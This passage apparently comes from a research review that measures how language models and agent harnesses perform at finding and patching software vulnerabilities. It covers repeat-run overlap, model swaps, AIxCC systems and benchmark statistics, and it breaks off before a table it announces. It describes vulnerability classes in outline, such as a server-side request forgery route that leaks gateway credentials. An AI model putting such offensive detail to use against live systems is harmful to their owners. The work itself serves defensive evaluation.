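The agents may read the code but not run it, so they get none of the feedback from crashes that CyberGym provides.

Galea Curmi and Wilde then merged reports of the same fault, had a model from a different family review each new one, and required a working PoC against an isolated copy of the program. They call each distinct fault a root cause. Merging affects how much the models' findings appear to overlap. In the image program from the first section, one model might report the unchecked colour count and another the copy that overflows. One fix removes both, so they are one root cause, and counting them as two would make the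 models appear to disagree. Galea Curmi and Wilde call this matching the hardest part of scaling up such a study.

The target, referred to as Conduit, is a production TypeScript gateway that passes requests from applications to the companies that host language models. DeepSec examined about 150 of its files. The source code is public, so the models may have seen it in training, but the vulnerabilities were not public at the time of the scan, so the models are unlikely to have recalled them from an advisory or a patch.

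The 48 runs found 265 security root causes. Of these, 55 are server-side request forgery or closely related faults, and another 68 let a caller get around the gateway's own policies. In one confirmed case of server-side request forgery, a caller can override the address to which the gateway forwards a request. An old route through the program skips the check on that address, so an attacker can make the gateway send its credentials to a server of the attacker's choice. The models rated 91 of the 265 root causes as critical or high severity, but the project's maintainers usually thought such ratings were too high, partly because the models' ratings can't account for protections outside the source code.

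### What 48 runs found

An average run found about 70 of the 265 root causes, or roughly a quarter. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found the most. Its first run found 127 and its second found 115, with 82 in both, so the two runs together found 160, or 60.4% of the total.

If two runs have a Jaccard index of J, each finds on average (1 + J)/2 of their combined total. The 24 configurations had indices between 0.35 and 0.83, so one run recovers between 68% and 91% of what the same model finds in two, as Galea Curmi and Wilde report. The two configurations with the fewest findings produced both extremes. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite found 13 root causes and then 10, with 6 in common. Gemma-4-31B found 19 and then 23, including all of the first 19. Gemma's results were the most repeatable in the experiment because it found mostly the same small set both times. The other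 22 configurations had indices between 0.41 and 0.62, so a second run raised their totals by 23% to 42%.

Of the 265 root causes, 38 (14.3%) were found by only one configuration. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that the models complement each other and that good coverage takes a combination of them. All the configurations together found far more than any single one, but they had 48 runs, while GLM-5.3 had two. We don't know how many root causes GLM-5.3 would find in 48 runs, but its two runs allow a rough estimate. The second run found 65% of what the first had found. If it also found 65% of everything GLM-5.3 can find, its 115 findings imply a total of about 178. This is probably too low, because easy bugs turn up in both runs and inflate the 65%. The true figure could be close to 178 or much nearer to 265.

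Other models may also be able to find a bug that appears on only one model's list. Suppose a bug is so obscure that each model has a 1-in-50 chance of finding it in any run. In 48 runs it would most likely turn up once or not at all, and if it turned up once, it would be on only one model's list. A bug that one configuration found in both of its runs, and that the other 46 runs missed, would be much better evidence of a real difference. Galea Curmi and Wilde don't report how many of the 38 were like that. They also publish the Jaccard index only for repeat runs of the same configuration, not for pairs of different ones. They have the lists for that comparison, and a table of anonymous bug numbers would let others make it without exposing Conduit's users.

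Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed another 65 defects, both ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities, that none of these 48 runs had reported. Some of them came from findings that a model had made and then rejected.

Ordinary bugs, meaning defects with no security consequence, show more clearly that models differ in what they find. DeepSec also has models look for these, and the 48 runs found 511 of them. In the same runner, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and its successor Kimi K3 had nearly equal security results, averaging 77 and 83 root causes per run, but Kimi K2.6 found 70.5 ordinary bugs per run and Kimi K3 found 129.

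### Successive models in the same runner

All 24 configurations used the same DeepSec stages, but they did not all use the same runner. Fifteen models ran in mini-SWE-agent, the three Claude models in Claude Code, three OpenAI models in Codex, Composer-2.5 and Grok 4.6 in Cursor, and GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenCode. Only the mini-SWE-agent group allows a broad comparison of models with the runner held fixed. In that group, the average number of confirmed security findings per run ranged from 11.5 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to 121 for GLM-5.3, a far wider range than differences between repeat runs could produce. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 105.5, but it ran in Codex, so the gap between it and GLM-5.3 could come from the model or from the runner.

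Some differences remained even with a shared runner. Qwen 3.8 found 108 root causes in its first run, which used text actions, and 84 in its second, which used native tool calls and a different hosting company.

The cleanest model swaps in the experiment compare successive models from one company in the same runner. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

| Runner | Model | Confirmed security findings, runs 1 and 2 | Average | False-report rate | Rejected or unresolved reports per run |
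|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.1 | 81, 62 | 71.5 | 28.4% | about 28 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.3 | 127, 115 | 121 | 15.0% | about 21 |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 | 59, 79 | 69 | 26.3% | about 25 |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 49, 51 | 50 | 5.5% | about 3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68, 62 | 65 | 20.3% | about 17 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 35, 64 | 49.5 | 12.0% | about 7 |
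| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 67, 86 | 76.5 | 15.8% | about 14 |

Across all 24 configurations, the two runs differ by 10 findings on average. Pooling these differences gives a standard error of about 10 findings for the gap between two models' averages. The gain of 49.5 from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.3 is about five times the standard error, so it is almost certainly real, at least on this codebase. DeepSeek's loss of 19 is about twice the standard error. The gain of 6 from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance.

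The Claude results are harder to interpret because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ran at high reasoning effort the first time and at the maximum setting the second time, while Opus 5 ran at high effort both times. Opus 4.8 found fewer root causes on average than Opus 4.6, but all of the decline comes from the high-effort runs, where Opus 4.6 found 68 and Opus 4.8 found 35. At the maximum setting they found 62 and 64. Opus 4.8 may depend more on reasoning effort than Opus 4.6, or its first run may just have gone badly, and one run at each setting isn't enough to tell. Opus 4.8's longer run, at the maximum setting, found 31 of the 35 root causes from its high-effort run, so the shorter run seems to have stopped early rather than looked for different things.

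### Detecting a bug and reporting it

A model can return more confirmed vulnerabilities because it detects more of them or because it reports more uncertain cases. These lead to different patterns of error. If only the model's threshold for reporting changes, its confirmed findings and false reports should rise or fall together.

GLM-5.3 confirmed many more root causes than GLM-5.1 and had fewer reports rejected. A greater tendency to report can't explain this by itself, so GLM-5.3 must be better at noticing vulnerabilities, at telling them from harmless code, or both.

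The newer DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 19 fewer confirmed findings per run, and its rejected or unresolved findings fell by about 22, from 25. A stricter standard for reporting could explain this without any change in ability, provided that the model's doubtful findings were mostly the wrong ones. The model could also have become worse at noticing vulnerabilities but better at judging them.

The findings that the newer version discarded suggest that it reported fewer vulnerabilities because it applied a stricter standard. Over its two runs, it discarded 100 of its own findings at the revalidation stage, and later review judged 66 of them correct. Many repeated a finding that it had kept elsewhere. Even without the repeats, it kept only 77.4% of the genuine defects it had noticed, the lowest share among the 12 configurations that Galea Curmi and Wilde checked in this way. That share covers ordinary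 bugs as well as vulnerabilities. If it also holds for vulnerabilities alone, the newer version noticed about 65 per run and reported 50. The older version reported 69, but it was not among the 12, so how many more it noticed and discarded is unknown.

A team may prefer the newer DeepSeek model if it wants few false alarms, or the older one if it has time to review every report. An experimenter could compare how well the two models detect bugs by asking each to report every possible bug with a confidence level, then counting confirmed findings at the same number of false reports.

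### Repeat runs on known bugs

Some experiments show the effect of chance more directly by running each model several times on a single known bug. *Needles and haystacks*, from the security company Semgrep, gave each model eight attempts at the FreeBSD overflow that Fort had used to dispute Anthropic's claims, this time with the whole file. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven attempts, though only after a wrong first finding. GPT-5.4 identified it in two and missed the bug in the other six. If both models had the same chance of success, a split this uneven would occur about once in 25 experiments.

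If each model had been run only once, there would have been about a 66% chance that only Opus 4.6 found the bug, a 22% chance that both models did, and a 9% chance that neither did. Opus 4.6 found the bug more reliably, but GPT-5.4's two successes went further towards explaining the full chain of faults than any of Opus 4.6's. When Semgrep gave the models only the vulnerable function, both identified the bug, as Fort's models had.

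In Vidoc Security's tests on the subtler OpenBSD bug, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the bug in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder. If GPT-5.4 also had three runs, the difference could be due to chance, since three successes placed at random among six runs would all go to the same model one time in ten.

Agreement between runs also depends on the kind of bug. Snyk ran identical scans of JavaScript code five times and compared the results with a reference list from its own commercial scanner, Snyk Code. Of the 158 distinct findings by Claude that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five scans. Claude's other findings were much less stable. The matched findings tended to be familiar patterns, which a model is likely to recognise every time. A benchmark made up of such patterns would make repeat runs look far more consistent than they were on Conduit.

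Vercel's *DeepsecBench* scores models mainly on how many of 231 known findings in another codebase they recover. It runs each model three times and publishes the median, so one unlucky run can't decide a model's rank. The median doesn't show how much the three runs found in total, which a team needs to know before paying for a second scan.

### Echo's three models

In November 2026 the security company Echo announced in a press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), that three models had found almost entirely different vulnerabilities in the same code. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in one vulnerability-hunting framework on three open-source projects (two Java libraries and a JavaScript package). After filtering, 121 distinct issues remained, of which 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models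 and one by all three.

Echo has a commercial interest in this result, because low overlap between models strengthens the case for its product Echo Frontier, which runs several models to look for unknown vulnerabilities. Echo sells customers private patches for these vulnerabilities (Sugue, 2026, *Echo launches Frontier to patch AI-found zero-days*). No fuller technical report appears to be public. Echo is also withholding the names of the projects until their maintainers have dealt with the vulnerabilities (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*), so outsiders can't repeat the test.

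According to Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, the main weakness is that each model ran only once per project, so Echo did not measure how much one model's findings vary between runs. Suppose one model had run three times, with an independent 16% chance of finding each bug in each run. Of 121 distinct findings, about 101 would have appeared in only one run, 19 in two and 1 in all three. Echo's figures for bugs found by one, two and three models are 100, 20 and 1. One would expect such figures from either three different models or three runs of one model that finds a small share of the bugs each time.

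That simple calculation treats all bugs as equally hard, and the results on Conduit suggest that real repeat runs agree more. If Echo's three lists were of similar length, the average Jaccard index between two models was about 0.09. On Conduit, nearly all configurations had an index above 0.4 between their own repeat runs. If repeat runs on Echo's projects were equally consistent, most of the disagreement would come from differences between the models.

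Echo's framework seems to leave models more choice about where to look than DeepSec, which gives every model the same files, so their results may well have been less consistent. One confirmed bug, which only Mythos found, lets a 512-byte input crash programs that use a popular archive package. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code and that GPT-5.6 Sol had examined it while looking for another kind of attack. A model that found the bug in one run could miss it in a second for either reason.

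Filtering also affects the overlap. The models began with 446 findings, eight of which all three had flagged. Echo then removed false positives, unreachable code and documented behaviour, which left 121 findings, including only one of the eight. Some of the 121 are still doubtful. Echo tested the 55 that the models had rated high or critical, using PoCs written by GLM-5.3, one of the models being compared. Echo confirmed 31 at high severity, found 11 to be less serious than the models had said, and could not get the other 13 to work. When only one model makes a mistaken report, these figures count it as a vulnerability that the other two missed, which exaggerates the disagreement. The overlap among the 31 would be more informative than the overlap among all 121.

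Cloudflare, which runs a large network of web servers, got a different result when it replaced Claude Mythos Preview with other frontier models in its own harness. It reported that the other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" and fell behind mainly in combining several bugs into one working attack. Cloudflare gave no counts, so the two accounts can't be compared closely, but the overlap between models is evidently not always near zero.

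Echo could settle much of this by running all three models again with its existing setup. It reported costs of about $22 for GLM-5.3, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 for Mythos, so the repeat runs would cost around $355 before validation. If the second Mythos run shared half of its findings with the first, the models would clearly differ in what they find. If it shared a tenth, running Mythos twice might widen coverage as much as adding another model.

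## Systems that use several models: the evidence from AIxCC

Most of the experiments so far used one model for the whole task. The systems in DARPA's AIxCC competition divided the task among several models and combined them with fuzzers and static analysis (examining code without running it). Such a system has no single model to swap, and the competition's scoreboard doesn't show how much any one model contributed.

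### The competition and its systems

AIxCC was a competition, held from 2023 to 2025, to build systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java projects without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the final using the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' records. In the final, each system ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. The 48 scored challenges contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, and the organisers wrote most of these for the competition to keep them out of the models' training data. Each team could spend up to $50,000 on models and $85,000 on cloud computing.

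A PoV earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and late submissions earned less. Systems also earned points for judging reports from other tools and for linking a PoV to the right patch. They lost points for inaccurate submissions.

Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, ran several fuzzers alongside symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach a given line of code. Models wrote starting inputs for the fuzzers, looked for likely bugs and tried to trigger them, and eight patching agents wrote fixes. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, give the planned budget: $21,933 for Anthropic's models, $20,052 for OpenAI's, $7,940 for Google's and $75 for xAI's. The patching agents had twice as much for Anthropic's models as for OpenAI's, while the largest bug-finding module had equal amounts for both. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), Team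 Atlanta was the only finalist known to use models it had fine-tuned itself, which were based on Llama 7B.

Trail of Bits, which came second, gave models a narrower role. Its system, Buttercup, ran standard fuzzers, had models write test cases for them, and divided patching among four agents. The team avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed mid-range ones would be enough once the harness broke a problem into small steps.

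Theori (2025), which placed third, built its system, RoboDuck, around language models and kept fuzzing as a backup. Two models scanned the code for bugs. A quick classification then scored each suspected bug for about $0.001 per report, and an agent examined at most the top fifth for about $0.50 per report. Three models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3) tried in parallel to write a PoV, and RoboDuck stopped the other two as soon as one succeeded.

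The fourth team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, used its models in sequence. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes 10 strategies for triggering bugs and 13 for patching them. The team's system, FuzzingBrain, had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for each bug-triggering strategy. Each model had up to five attempts, and if all of them failed, the next model on a fixed list took over. Ordinary fuzzing ran alongside but produced only one or two PoVs in the three practice rounds.

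### Why the scoreboard can't isolate the model

After the final, Trail of Bits (2025) published each team's spending. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists the scores and each team's three most-used models. The table combines these sources for the top six teams. The seventh, Lacrosse, scored 9.6 points.

| Team | Score | Most-used models | Model spending | Computing | Cost per point |
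|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | $29,400 | $73,900 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | $21,100 | $18,500 | $181 |
| Theori | 210.7 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | $11,500 | $20,300 | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | $12,200 | $63,200 | $490 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $2,900 | $54,900 | $425 |
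| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,100 | $38,700 | $379 |

Trail of Bits called language models "money well-spent", and the two teams that spent the most on them finished first and second. However, high spending can result from success as well as cause it, because a system that crashes stops incurring model costs. Theori and Fuzzing Brain spent nearly the same on models, yet Theori scored 57 more points with a third of Fuzzing Brain's computing budget. The two teams used different models in different harnesses, so the table can't show what caused the difference in score.

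The result of the sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, is the clearest reason not to read the scores as a ranking of models. The team spent about 4% as much on models as Team Atlanta did. By the organisers' count, it found 41 of the 70 known vulnerabilities and Team Atlanta found 43. It finished nearly 290 points behind Team Atlanta mainly because it earned few points for patches, most of which it lost to a bug in its submission code.

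Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because of a challenge whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day, and the team lost the logs that might have explained why. A missing parameter had also disabled FuzzingBrain's check on patches, so it submitted many untested ones. Even Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one Java project. Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits without the penalties for inaccurate submissions. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether a low score reflects weak methods, an outage or a poor strategy.

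Zhang, Park and colleagues also tested how much of the competition needed a language model. They ran ordinary fuzzing three times on the parts of each project known to be vulnerable, and it triggered 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the finalists each triggered between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that this fuzzing missed, which the researchers credit largely to language models. Those vulnerabilities are better evidence of what the models contributed than the total score is, but they don't show which model was responsible because each finalist used several.

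### What a swap means with several models

Replacing every model in such a system with the same new one shows how well that model does across the whole pipeline, which helps a team that wants to rely on a single supplier. It doesn't show which jobs the model does well, because strong patching can make up for weak bug-finding.

Replacing the model in one role, such as writing PoVs, shows where a better model is worth paying for, but the result depends on the models in the other roles. Suppose a system triggers 40% of the bugs and patches half of those. A new patching model that fixes 80% of the triggered bugs would raise the share of all bugs fixed from 20% to 32%, a gain of 12 percentage points. If the system triggered 80% of the bugs, the same replacement would gain 24 points.

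The experimenter can also keep the same models and change the routing, the rules that decide which model gets each call. This shows whether a team is using its models well. Routing is code outside the models, so changing it is strictly a change to the harness, even though it changes how much work each model does.

The logs of a working system can't replace these experiments. When o3 is the first of RoboDuck's three models to write a PoV, the other two might have succeeded a minute later. In FuzzingBrain, a model low on the list gets only the bugs that earlier models failed to trigger, so it could be the best of the five and still have the lowest success rate.

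Running several models on the same job also makes the effect of replacing one of them look small. If three models each have an independent 50% chance of triggering a bug, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. Replacing one with a model that succeeds 80% of the time, an improvement of 30 percentage points, raises the system's success rate by only 7.5 points, to 95%.

### Tests of individual components

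Theori chose its design partly because it expected the system to improve "for free" as models improved. A model swap could test that prediction, but Theori's account of RoboDuck doesn't report one. Zhang, Park and colleagues did not attempt one either, because moving all seven systems to one platform and testing their parts under equal conditions would have cost too much. Kim and colleagues did evaluate Team Atlanta's fine-tuned model, but it retrieved relevant code for patching, so the evaluation concerns repair more than discovery.

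Zhang, Park and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, with one model in two patching harnesses. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code and in MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Atlantis, and supplied a working PoV for each of the 63 vulnerabilities. MultiRetrieval produced patches that passed the automatic tests for 57 vulnerabilities, and Claude Code did so for 53. Experts then rejected many of these patches, some because they stopped the crash without fixing its cause, which left 31 for MultiRetrieval and 33 for Claude Code. These results are too close to rank the two harnesses, and the automatic tests alone would have greatly overstated how well both performed.

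A later benchmark provided a clean model swap on AIxCC vulnerabilities. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hosts a common framework for running systems like the finalists', and its *CRSBench Results* cover 51 vulnerabilities from the final. Each system had to find a vulnerability and then fix it, using the same prompts, and a success in any of three trials counted. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 and fixed 42 of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 found 23 and fixed 16. Opus 4.6 cost about ten times as much per trial.

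Each of the five systems in the full experiment used a different model, although OpenSSF describes the experiment as changing only the coding-agent harness. GLM-5.1 running in OpenCode found 43 vulnerabilities, Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI found 31, and GPT-5.4-mini in Codex found 30. Only the two Claude models shared a harness, so only the comparison between them isolates the model.

The Claude results also allow a rough estimate of the effect of swapping the model in only one role. Opus 4.6 fixed 89% of the bugs it found, and Haiku 4.5 fixed 70%. If those rates held in mixed pairs, the system would complete about 33 of the 51 with Opus finding bugs and Haiku fixing them, and about 21 with the roles reversed. Haiku alone completed 16, so upgrading the finder would add about 17 and upgrading the fixer about 5. The estimate of 17 is probably too high because the bugs that only Opus found may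 also be harder to fix. OpenSSF reports no runs with mixed pairs, but they would be an inexpensive way to learn which role needs the better model.

### The FuzzingBrain Leaderboard

The Fuzzing Brain team adapted its competition system to test models more directly. For the FuzzingBrain Leaderboard, Sheng, Xu and colleagues took 36 challenges from the AIxCC practice rounds, 16 in C and 20 in Java, and restricted FuzzingBrain to one model for both triggering and patching vulnerabilities. They ran it on one machine instead of about 100, computed the static analysis in advance, and stopped each run after an hour.

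They also supplied the fuzzer that could reach the vulnerability. An AIxCC project often has many fuzzers, each of which feeds inputs to a different part of the code. One project, Dropbear, has 17, and compiling each with three sanitizers gives 51 programs to try. In one practice round, the team used up its OpenAI credit and later found that it had spent much of the money on fuzzers that couldn't reach the vulnerable code. The Leaderboard removes that part of the search, so its scores measure how well a model triggers and patches a bug once the system has a fuzzer that can reach it.

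Each PoV earns 2 points and each patch earns 6. The paper that introduces the Leaderboard gives no model scores, and FuzzingBrain's announcement says only in words that there are large gaps between models, with some better at triggering bugs, others better at patching, and some stronger in one programming language. The scores are on a live web page, which the team planned to update monthly.

If models do have different strengths, the choice of weights can decide the ranking, as in this invented example:

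| | PoVs | Patches | Score at 2 and 6 points | Score at 2 points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 10 | 108 | 68 |
| Model B | 18 | 14 | 120 | 64 |

Model A triggers a third more bugs than Model B but scores 12 points lower under the Leaderboard's weights. Model B leads whenever a patch is worth more than 1.5 times as much as a PoV. Someone choosing a model to find vulnerabilities should therefore compare the PoV counts and ignore the total score.

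The patch counts are harder to interpret. FuzzingBrain normally starts on a patch only when it has a PoV, so a model that triggers few bugs also gets few to repair. Giving every model the same set of PoVs would separate skill at repairing bugs from skill at triggering them. The Leaderboard also leaves out AIxCC's deductions for slow and inaccurate submissions, so a model that submits many bad patches before a good one loses no points.

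AIxCC seems to have planned its own comparison of models. Its *Open Source Archive* lists a Cyber Reasoning Unified Model Benchmark System (CRUMBS) among the materials that outsiders can use, but gives no results for any model.

### FuzzingBrain V2 against the 2025 finalists

The team has since rebuilt its system. In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on the 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities from the final. It triggered 36, compared with 29 for Team Atlanta's system and 14 for the original FuzzingBrain during the competition.

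The new version used Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, all of which Anthropic released after the final. The finalists' newest Claude models were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The comparison therefore changes both the models and the harness, so the gain of 22 over the original FuzzingBrain can't be credited to either alone.

FuzzingBrain V2 had easier conditions too. Sheng, Chen and colleagues gave it the right fuzzer and sanitizer for each vulnerability, whereas the finalists had to divide their effort among all the fuzzers and sanitizers. The finalists' totals also reflect outages, such as when the original FuzzingBrain stopped producing results after the fourth day. Ordinary fuzzing is a better baseline because Zhang, Park and colleagues also aimed it at the vulnerable code. Without any language model, it triggered 30 of the same 40 vulnerabilities over three runs, one more than the winning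 system. FuzzingBrain V2 found six more than this baseline.

Sheng, Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and it triggered 26. Claude Code had the right fuzzer and sanitizer, up to two hours per challenge, and a person to guide it. This comparison is better evidence for the new harness than the one with the finalists, because both systems used Claude 4.5 models and had the same help in choosing a fuzzer. But it still doesn't isolate the harness's effect, because FuzzingBrain V2 had up to four hours on some challenges and gave much of its work to Sonnet 4.5.

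The paper also reports tests that removed parts of FuzzingBrain V2 one at a time. The system triggered 28 vulnerabilities without the tools that trace a program as it runs, and 19 without the fuzzer that works on one suspected bug at a time. The models stayed the same, so these tests measure the effect of parts of the harness. The paper reports no run of the new system with the models of mid-2025. Such a run would show how much of the improvement came from newer models.

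### Counting every crash

For the team's latest benchmark, *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) ran three Claude models in the same simple harness on 77 challenges from 43 projects. Each model received the source code and a tool for running inputs on the compiled program, with a limit of 100 turns or 30 minutes per challenge. FuzzingBrain-Bench counts any crash in the project or its libraries that happens the same way three times in a row, whereas CyberGym accepts only the known bug.

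The benchmark identifies each crash by a signature, which consists of the kind of fault and up to three function names. One bug can produce several signatures if different paths lead to it, so the counts are of signatures, not separate bugs. At most three signatures count per challenge, and each earns 1 to 5 points depending on the challenge's difficulty. The equal-weight totals below, calculated from the published counts, give every signature one point and keep the limit of three.

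| Model | Challenges with a crash | Score out of 579 | Equal-weight total | Median turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | 107 | 51 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | 103 | 100 | $253 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | 54 | 100 | $43 |

Most of Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6 comes from the difficulty weights, which Sheng, Kezic and colleagues derived from the same three models' results. A signature is worth 1 point if all three models crashed the challenge, and 4 points if only one model did and it found no more than two signatures. Opus 4.8 was that model in 9 of 11 cases. With equal weights, its lead falls from 40 points to 4. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular and plan to derive the weights from a wider range of models.

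Opus 4.8 has a clearer advantage in the number of challenges with a crash, which doesn't depend on the weights. Of the 18 challenges that only one of the two models crashed, Opus 4.8 crashed 14 and Sonnet 4.6 crashed 4. If each model had been equally likely to be the one that crashed each challenge, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 32 experiments.

Opus 4.8 crashed more of the challenges but often stopped early. It used a median of 51 turns, despite being prompted to search as thoroughly as possible, while the other two models usually continued to the limit. On the 33 challenges that all three crashed, Opus 4.8 collected 58 countable signatures and Sonnet 4.6 collected 66. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues attribute Opus 4.8's shortfall to stopping early. Its lead might therefore be larger in a harness that prompted it to continue, as one variant of ExploitBench does.

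## When the ranking of models depends on the harness

Testing whether prompts to continue help Opus 4.8 more than Sonnet 4.6 requires running both models with and without those prompts. Cybench and CyberGym were too limited to establish such interactions between model and harness. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 vary both, and some report that the ranking of models reverses. On vulnerability tasks, most of these reversals depend on only a few successes. Experiments on general computer tasks give firmer evidence, and logs from both kinds of study show some of the causes.

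### VulnGym's nine combinations

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models locate vulnerabilities from a description. The tasks come from 184 GitHub security advisories, which are public notices about a vulnerability in a particular version of a program. The model receives the advisory's title and description along with the vulnerable source code, which it may read but not run. It has to name the line where an attacker's input enters, the operation that does the damage and the path between them. An advisory counts as located if, for at least one path, the model names the right file for both ends and is within five lines of each.

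The crossed experiment used the 31 hardest advisories, those with paths of at least nine steps. The table gives the share located, with the number of advisories in brackets.

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 9.68% (3) | 12.90% (4) | 12.90% (4) |
| OpenHands | 22.58% (7) | 6.45% (2) | 16.13% (5) |
| MiniSWE | 16.13% (5) | 16.13% (5) | 16.13% (5) |

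DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first in OpenHands and last in Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 came last in OpenHands and tied for first in Claude Code. Ji and colleagues conclude that the fit between model and harness is critical, and that MiniSWE is comparatively stable. The differences look smaller as counts than as percentages. GLM-5.2's score halved because it located two advisories instead of four.

Even the largest gap between two models in one harness, 7 successes against 2 in OpenHands, could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, treating the two scores as separate samples of 31, gives a probability of about 0.15 that the nine successes would split at least this unevenly if the models were equally good. This p-value is above the conventional threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

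Both models worked on the same 31 advisories, so a paired test would suit the data better. McNemar's test uses only the advisories that exactly one model located, and checks whether one model located more of them than chance would explain. It requires the result for each advisory, and the paper gives only totals. Even so, the difference is not significant, whichever advisories the models located. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash located both of GLM-5.2's advisories and five more, the split is 5 to 0 and p is 0.06. If the two models had no advisory in common, the split is 7 to 2 and p is 0.18.

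In a bigger experiment, pairing the models' results by vulnerability can change the p-value substantially. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's security-review command on web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. Opus 5 found 85 and Sonnet 5 found 73. A test that treats these as independent proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07. A paired test gives 0.004 because it uses only the vulnerabilities that one model found and the other missed, and Opus 5 found 14 of those 16.

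VulnGym's nine scores also vary no more than expected by chance. If every combination of model and harness had the same 14% chance of locating each advisory, the standard deviation of the counts would be about 2, and the actual figure is 1.4. The expected spread would be smaller if some advisories were easy for every model, so real differences may exist, but these totals don't show them. MiniSWE's three scores of 5 don't show that it is especially stable either.

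A second VulnGym task gives better evidence of an interaction between model and harness. Ji and colleagues told the model where the attacker's input enters and asked it to find the dangerous operations. GLM-5.2 found 13 of 43 in Claude Code but 1 in OpenHands, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7 in Claude Code and 9 in OpenHands. The difference between the two models therefore changes by 33 percentage points from one harness to the other, about three times the standard error of that change. This is the most striking of several comparisons, and some of the 43 operations belong to the same advisory, so the experiment needs repeating.

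GLM-5.2 seems to have had trouble submitting answers in OpenHands. The published rates imply that it submitted about 75 candidate locations there and 249 in Claude Code. On the main task, GLM-5.2 in OpenHands accounted for 18 of the 39 failures in which a model returned no usable finding. A missing answer is weak evidence of whether the model could recognise the vulnerability.

Ji and colleagues also swapped only the model, running four sizes of Qwen3.5 in Claude Code. The model with 27 billion parameters located 4 of the 31 hardest advisories, and those with 2, 4 and 9 billion located none. On the easiest advisories, however, the 4-billion model beat the 9-billion one.

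The paper reports that the newer frontier models improve on the largest Qwen3.5, but its main example compares Qwen3.5 in Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, so both the model and the harness differ. In Claude Code, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 located the same number of the hardest advisories as Qwen3.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash located one fewer.

### Predicting an input in SWE-Test

Shi and colleagues ask models for an input instead of a location. They ran a fuzzer on 16 C and C++ programs and recorded inputs that reached a new branch (one outcome of a decision in the code). In the image program, the target might be the path taken when the colour count exceeds 256. The model receives the source code and the branch, and has to write a file that sends the program down that path. The fuzzer's input, which is hidden from the model, proves that a solution exists. Since nobody has published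 that input, the model can't recall it from an advisory.

The benchmark has 60 such tasks, each with a 24-hour limit, and every combination of model and harness gets one trial per task. In the version with feedback, the model can submit a file and learn whether it made the program take the branch, reach the right function or cover part of the known route. Without feedback, the model works from the source code alone.

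Success at taking branches may be related to success at finding vulnerabilities, though the tasks differ. In a separate 12-hour search for real bugs, five models found 7, 5, 4, 2 and 0 confirmed bugs. Their pass rates on the branch task in Claude Code were in the same order, apart from one tie. The bug search used a preview version of the top model.

The table shows pass rates with feedback. It omits a single run in Codex, where Qwen3.7-Max scored 1.7%.

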